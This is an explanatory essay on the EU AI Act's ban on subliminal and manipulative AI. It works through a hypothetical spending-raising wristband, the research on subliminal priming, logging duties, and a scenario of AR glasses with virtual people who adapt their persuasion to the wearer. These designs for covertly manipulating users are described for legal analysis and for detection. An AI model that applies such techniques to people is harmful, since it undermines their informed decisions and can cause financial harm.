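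If the device numbered every command, a gap in the numbers would show that an entry had disappeared after it was numbered. If the recorder also made an entry every minute, missing entries would show when it was off. An outsider can test for other omissions by triggering 100 known outputs at random times, recording them with separate equipment and comparing that recording with the log. If the device independently lost one entry in 20, the chance that all 100 would appear in the log is about 0.6%.

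## The European ban on subliminal AI techniques

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that push people into harmful decisions through manipulative techniques or signals they don't notice. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To impose a fine, an authority would have to prove several separate facts, and a text log of a vibration or a background sound would establish very few of them.

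### What the ban requires

The guidelines in the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025) divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must apply:

1. A company sells the AI system in the EU or puts it into service, or someone uses it.
2. The system deploys "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
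3. The technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or has that objective. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts this link as a fifth condition and describes the overall threshold as high. It also notes that the European Parliament added financial harm during the negotiations. Without that addition, the ban would hardly apply to a device that only made people overspend.

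The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, for example if a system learned during training that a certain sound made people buy more. It would not apply if the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions.

The official texts address more than screens. Recital 29, an explanatory paragraph of the Act reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions machine-brain interfaces and virtual reality because they give "a higher degree of control" over the stimuli people receive. The Commission's guidelines refer to "audio, visual, or tactile media". Their examples include speech masked by other sounds, faint physical sensations that affect mood, and a game that reads brain activity through a headset and secretly trains the player's brain to reveal bank details.

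The wording suits muscle stimulation less well. Article 5(1)(a) concerns people who take a decision, and someone whose finger bends because of an electrical current may not have decided anything. The guidelines extend this slightly to people who "behave in a way" they otherwise wouldn't have. But the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would have the final say. The guidelines also recommend interpreting the bans narrowly because the fines are so high.

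### A wristband that raises spending

Suppose a company sells a wristband that delivers phone notifications. The wristband also gives very faint pulses while the wearer is using a partner shop's app, and the software learns from each wearer's purchases when to send them. The company gives the pulses to 10,000 randomly chosen wearers and withholds them from another 10,000. Wearers who get the pulses spend an average of €46 a month in the partner shops, and the others spend €40.

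| What an authority must prove | Evidence that would prove it |
|---|---|
| The wristband uses an AI system | The software and its training records, since a simple timer would not count |
| The pulses were hidden or manipulative | The measured strength of the vibration, and a test of whether wearers can detect it |
| The pulses changed what people bought | The company's comparison of wearers with and without pulses |
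| Wearers could not make an informed decision | What the company told them about the pulses, and when |
| Someone suffered significant harm, or probably would | Each wearer's extra spending, debts and refunds |
| The pulses led to the harm | Pulses and purchases recorded on one clock |

To find out whether the pulses were subliminal, a tester could give volunteers pairs of short intervals, with a pulse in only one, and ask which interval contained it. Someone who is guessing will usually be right 40 to 60 times out of 100. Asking people whether they felt anything can give a different answer, because some people choose correctly well over half the time but insist that they felt nothing. The Act doesn't define "subliminal", so it is unclear which test a court would prefer. For either test, the tester needs to know how strong the pulses were in daily use.

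The company's own comparison would be the best evidence that the pulses changed behaviour, which gives the company a reason not to run one. An outsider would struggle to produce similar evidence. If monthly spending has a standard deviation of €80, a study would need about 2,800 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the €6 difference. However, the authority doesn't have to show that the effect has already happened. Under the guidelines, it can rely on existing scientific knowledge and on information about how the system affects people in real life.

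Even the company's comparison doesn't show which purchases the pulses caused. The pulses account for €6 of every €46 spent in that group, or about 13%, but a wearer who regrets buying a coat could not prove that the pulses caused that purchase. The authority can still show that wearers lacked information. Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowledge of the system's possible effects on one's behaviour, so failing to disclose the pulses would count against the company. Clear disclosure and free consent would help the company, since the guidelines accept a language course that uses subliminal techniques openly and with the learner's agreement.

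Harm is probably the hardest condition to prove. The pulses bring in an extra €60,000 a month from the 10,000 wearers. If everyone spends €6 more a month, few people would call the harm significant. If the whole increase comes from 100 people, each of them spends an extra €600 a month, which could put some of them in serious debt. The average is the same, so the authority needs data on each person's spending. Under the guidelines, the number of people the system affects, how vulnerable they are and whether harm builds up over time also matter, but there must still be a material effect on individuals.

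A wristband that falls short of this threshold may still break other laws. EU consumer law bans misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy, without requiring significant harm. Consumer law would be the more promising route if the wristband caused a small but widespread rise in spending. EU media law bans all subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, but a vibrating wristband is unlikely to count as audiovisual advertising.

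### Stimuli that people cannot detect

The Commission's guidelines state, without citing experiments, that stimuli people don't consciously perceive may still influence their behaviour. The most famous supposed demonstration came in 1957, when James Vicary, an American market researcher, claimed that flashing "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" during films had raised sales. He later admitted that he had too little data to support the claim.

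Laboratory experiments have found real but mostly brief effects. In a typical experiment, a word appears for a few hundredths of a second, hidden among other images, and the participant then sorts a second word as fast as possible. In 2009 Eva Van den Bussche and colleagues combined many such experiments and found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations when people sorted words by meaning, which is large, although the reaction times differed by milliseconds. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues had reported in 1996 that the hidden word made a difference only if the second word followed within about a tenth of a second.

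Hidden words can occasionally affect a choice. In two small experiments published in 2006, Johan Karremans and colleagues flashed the name of an iced tea brand for 23 milliseconds at a time. Participants were more likely to choose that brand immediately afterwards, but only if they were thirsty. The same group later found that warning people about subliminal advertising weakened its effect. Simon Ruch and colleagues reported in 2016 that hidden pairings of faces and occupations affected participants' guesses about those people's incomes almost half an hour later. None of these experiments shows a lasting change in what people buy.

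The evidence on sound gives little support to subliminal persuasion. In 1991 Greenwald and colleagues gave more than 200 volunteers commercial tapes with hidden messages meant to improve memory or self-esteem, and put the wrong label on some of the tapes. After about a month of daily use, the messages had improved neither, but more than a third of the volunteers believed they had improved in the area named on the label.

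Touch can affect the body even when a person cannot detect it. Attila Priplata and colleagues had 27 people stand on insoles that vibrated too weakly for them to feel. The participants swayed less, and the older ones benefited more than the younger ones. The vibration helped their balance while it was on, and the effect involved no decision.

The hypothetical wristband's 15% increase in spending would therefore be surprising. A flashed brand name identifies a product, but a faint pulse means nothing unless the wearer has learned to associate it with something. A company accused of breaking the ban could use this research in its defence, since the authority would have to show that the effect was likely. The authority could rebut that defence with the company's own sales data, if it obtained them.

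### Cues that people notice but misunderstand

A wearer can feel a vibration clearly without realising that it affects what they buy. Similarly, the shoppers beside the wine display heard French or German music without realising that it influenced them, and people who mistake a wristband's false heartbeat for their own feel the pulse without realising its effect.

How the law treats such cues is uncertain. The guidelines describe subliminal techniques as ones that leave people unaware of the influence, of how it works or of its effects on their decisions. Taken literally, this would include the accordion music. But the guidelines' examples are mostly stimuli that people don't consciously notice, and a court might limit the ban to those. The authority could instead argue that the cue was purposefully manipulative. The guidelines give the example of background audio that makes people so anxious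 that their behaviour causes significant harm. They also say that a technique people are aware of can still be manipulative if they can't resist it.

The evidence that noticeable cues influence people is broader, but it also has problems. A 2016 analysis by Evan Weingarten and colleagues combined 133 studies in which people came across words connected to an action or goal. The average effect on behaviour was about 0.35 standard deviations. That figure covers both visible and hidden words, and some well-known findings in the field have failed to replicate. One was that people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues found no such effect when they repeated the experiment with automatic timing, but it appeared in a second experiment when the people running the sessions expected it.

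Regulators would be making a mistake if they concentrated on stimuli below the threshold of awareness. A voice that sounds more urgent or a pulse that feels like a racing heart could more plausibly change a decision, and a company doesn't have to hide either one.

### Which devices must keep logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires only high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The spending wristband might not be high-risk. A product can be high-risk if AI is one of its safety components or if the product is itself an AI system, but in either case the law must also require an outside body to assess it. Ordinary consumer wristbands seldom need such an assessment. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also clarifies that software intended only for convenience or assistance does not perform a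 safety function.

The other route to high-risk status is Annex III of the Act, a list of sensitive uses that includes inferring emotions from biometric data. A wristband that timed its pulses using only the wearer's past purchases would probably fall outside the list. One that used heart rate to estimate when the wearer was excited would probably be high-risk and need a log. Two products with the same vibration and effect on spending could therefore be subject to different requirements.

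Neither would have to comply yet, because the 2026 regulation postponed the duties for uses in Annex III until 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. A model already on sale by the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new requirements unless its design changes significantly. A manufacturer could therefore sell the same emotion-sensing wristband for years without the required log.

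When the duty does apply, the logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system, but they may not provide the right evidence because Article 12 doesn't require a measurement of what reached the wearer. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs, times and errors are insufficient where people and AI work together, because many failures come from confusion over who should act, check or correct a mistake.

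Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, criticises the vagueness of "significant harm" and the lack of a high-risk category for subliminal systems. A subliminal system is illegal if the harm is significant, but if the harm seems smaller, these two problems together mean that the company may have no duty to keep the records that would show whether it really is.

The 2026 amendments did not delay the ban. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the chapter on penalties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and enforcement of the rules already in force began in August 2026. Courts have therefore had little time to clarify the ban's terms. Anyone with reason to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority. The EU's AI Office supervises some systems directly, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.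 It can order such a company to keep data that an investigation needs, but this doesn't help if the data was never recorded, as when a wristband doesn't measure the strength of its pulses. The office must also publish its decisions on violations.

Laws on brain data don't fill this gap either. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information that their privacy laws protect. Both states define it as information obtained by measuring the nervous system, so a headset that only stimulates the brain produces none. If it also measures brain activity, the laws cover the recordings but not the stimulation. Chile's constitution has protected brain activity itself since 2021, as well as information derived from it, but leaves the detailed rules to legislation. Rules for medical devices deal with stimulation more directly, and in the EU they also cover some brain stimulators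 that have no medical purpose.

### Persuasion that responds to the wearer

In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026), of Unanimous AI, worries less about hidden stimuli than about systems that adjust their persuasion as they observe its effects. Rosenberg compares such a system to a thermostat. It tries to influence someone, detects their reaction and changes its tactics, repeating this until it achieves its goal.

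In one of Rosenberg's scenarios, someone who wants a new car is sitting in a café wearing AR glasses. While the person looks away, the glasses add a realistic virtual couple at the next table. The couple make small talk until the wearer's eyes or expression suggest that the wearer is listening, and then begin to praise a car. They keep talking about performance if the wearer seems more attentive when they mention the engine, and drop the sound system if the wearer loses interest in it. The wearer believes the couple are ordinary customers and doesn't know that these reactions influence the conversation.

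A transcript would show two people discussing a car, but not that they were virtual or why they changed the subject. A monitor would therefore also need the sensor readings and the goal the system was pursuing.

Rosenberg proposes a ban on real-time feedback loops in which AI agents optimise their persuasive effect on a person. Such a ban would be much easier to enforce than Article 5(1)(a), because an authority would only have to show that the system measured reactions and used them to persuade. The EU guidelines already give a similar example of manipulation, in which advertising software secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Under current law, however, the authority would still have to prove that significant harm was at least likely.

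One objection to the proposed ban is that useful devices also adapt to people's reactions. A tutor may rephrase an explanation when a student looks confused, and an adaptive brain implant has to respond to the patient's condition. Rosenberg acknowledges that imitating a user's speech and gestures could help assistants and tutors build rapport. The ban would still allow many of these devices because it is limited to persuasion, but some helpful devices do persuade. A coach that helps people stop smoking might work better if it noticed which arguments were persuading them. An exception for goals that the user has knowingly chosen would allow the coach and still prohibit the virtual couple.

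Another objection is that good salespeople have always watched their customers' faces. Rosenberg replies that the customer can watch the salesperson too, whereas an AI agent's expressions are fabricated. The agent may also have a detailed profile of the customer and a record of which tactics worked before, even if it appears as a different character each time. These are good reasons to expect an imbalance, but Rosenberg relies largely on scenarios and doesn't include an experiment comparing an agent that adapts to reactions with an otherwise identical one that doesn't. Such a comparison would show how much danger the feedback loop adds. Eight weeks of hidden chatbot persuasion had a small effect on political views, which is a reason not to assume that the loop adds a great deal of danger.

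Rosenberg would also ban companies from keeping the behavioural data their glasses collect. This would protect wearers from profiling but remove much of the evidence that a feedback loop existed. Storing the data briefly, under the wearer's control, would be a reasonable compromise.

Outsiders could also test for a feedback loop without the company's data. An actor wearing the glasses could pretend to be interested in the engine on 20 randomly chosen visits and in the sound system on another 20. If the virtual couple mostly talked about those two subjects and had no feedback, they would end up on the matching subject about half the time. The chance of them doing so on at least 32 of the 40 visits would be less than 1 in 1,000.

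The smoking coach would respond to an actor in much the same way, so the tester would still need to find out what goal the system had been given and who had chosen it. Both would probably be recorded in the company's instructions to the software and its contracts with advertisers, which an authority can demand but an independent tester usually can't.
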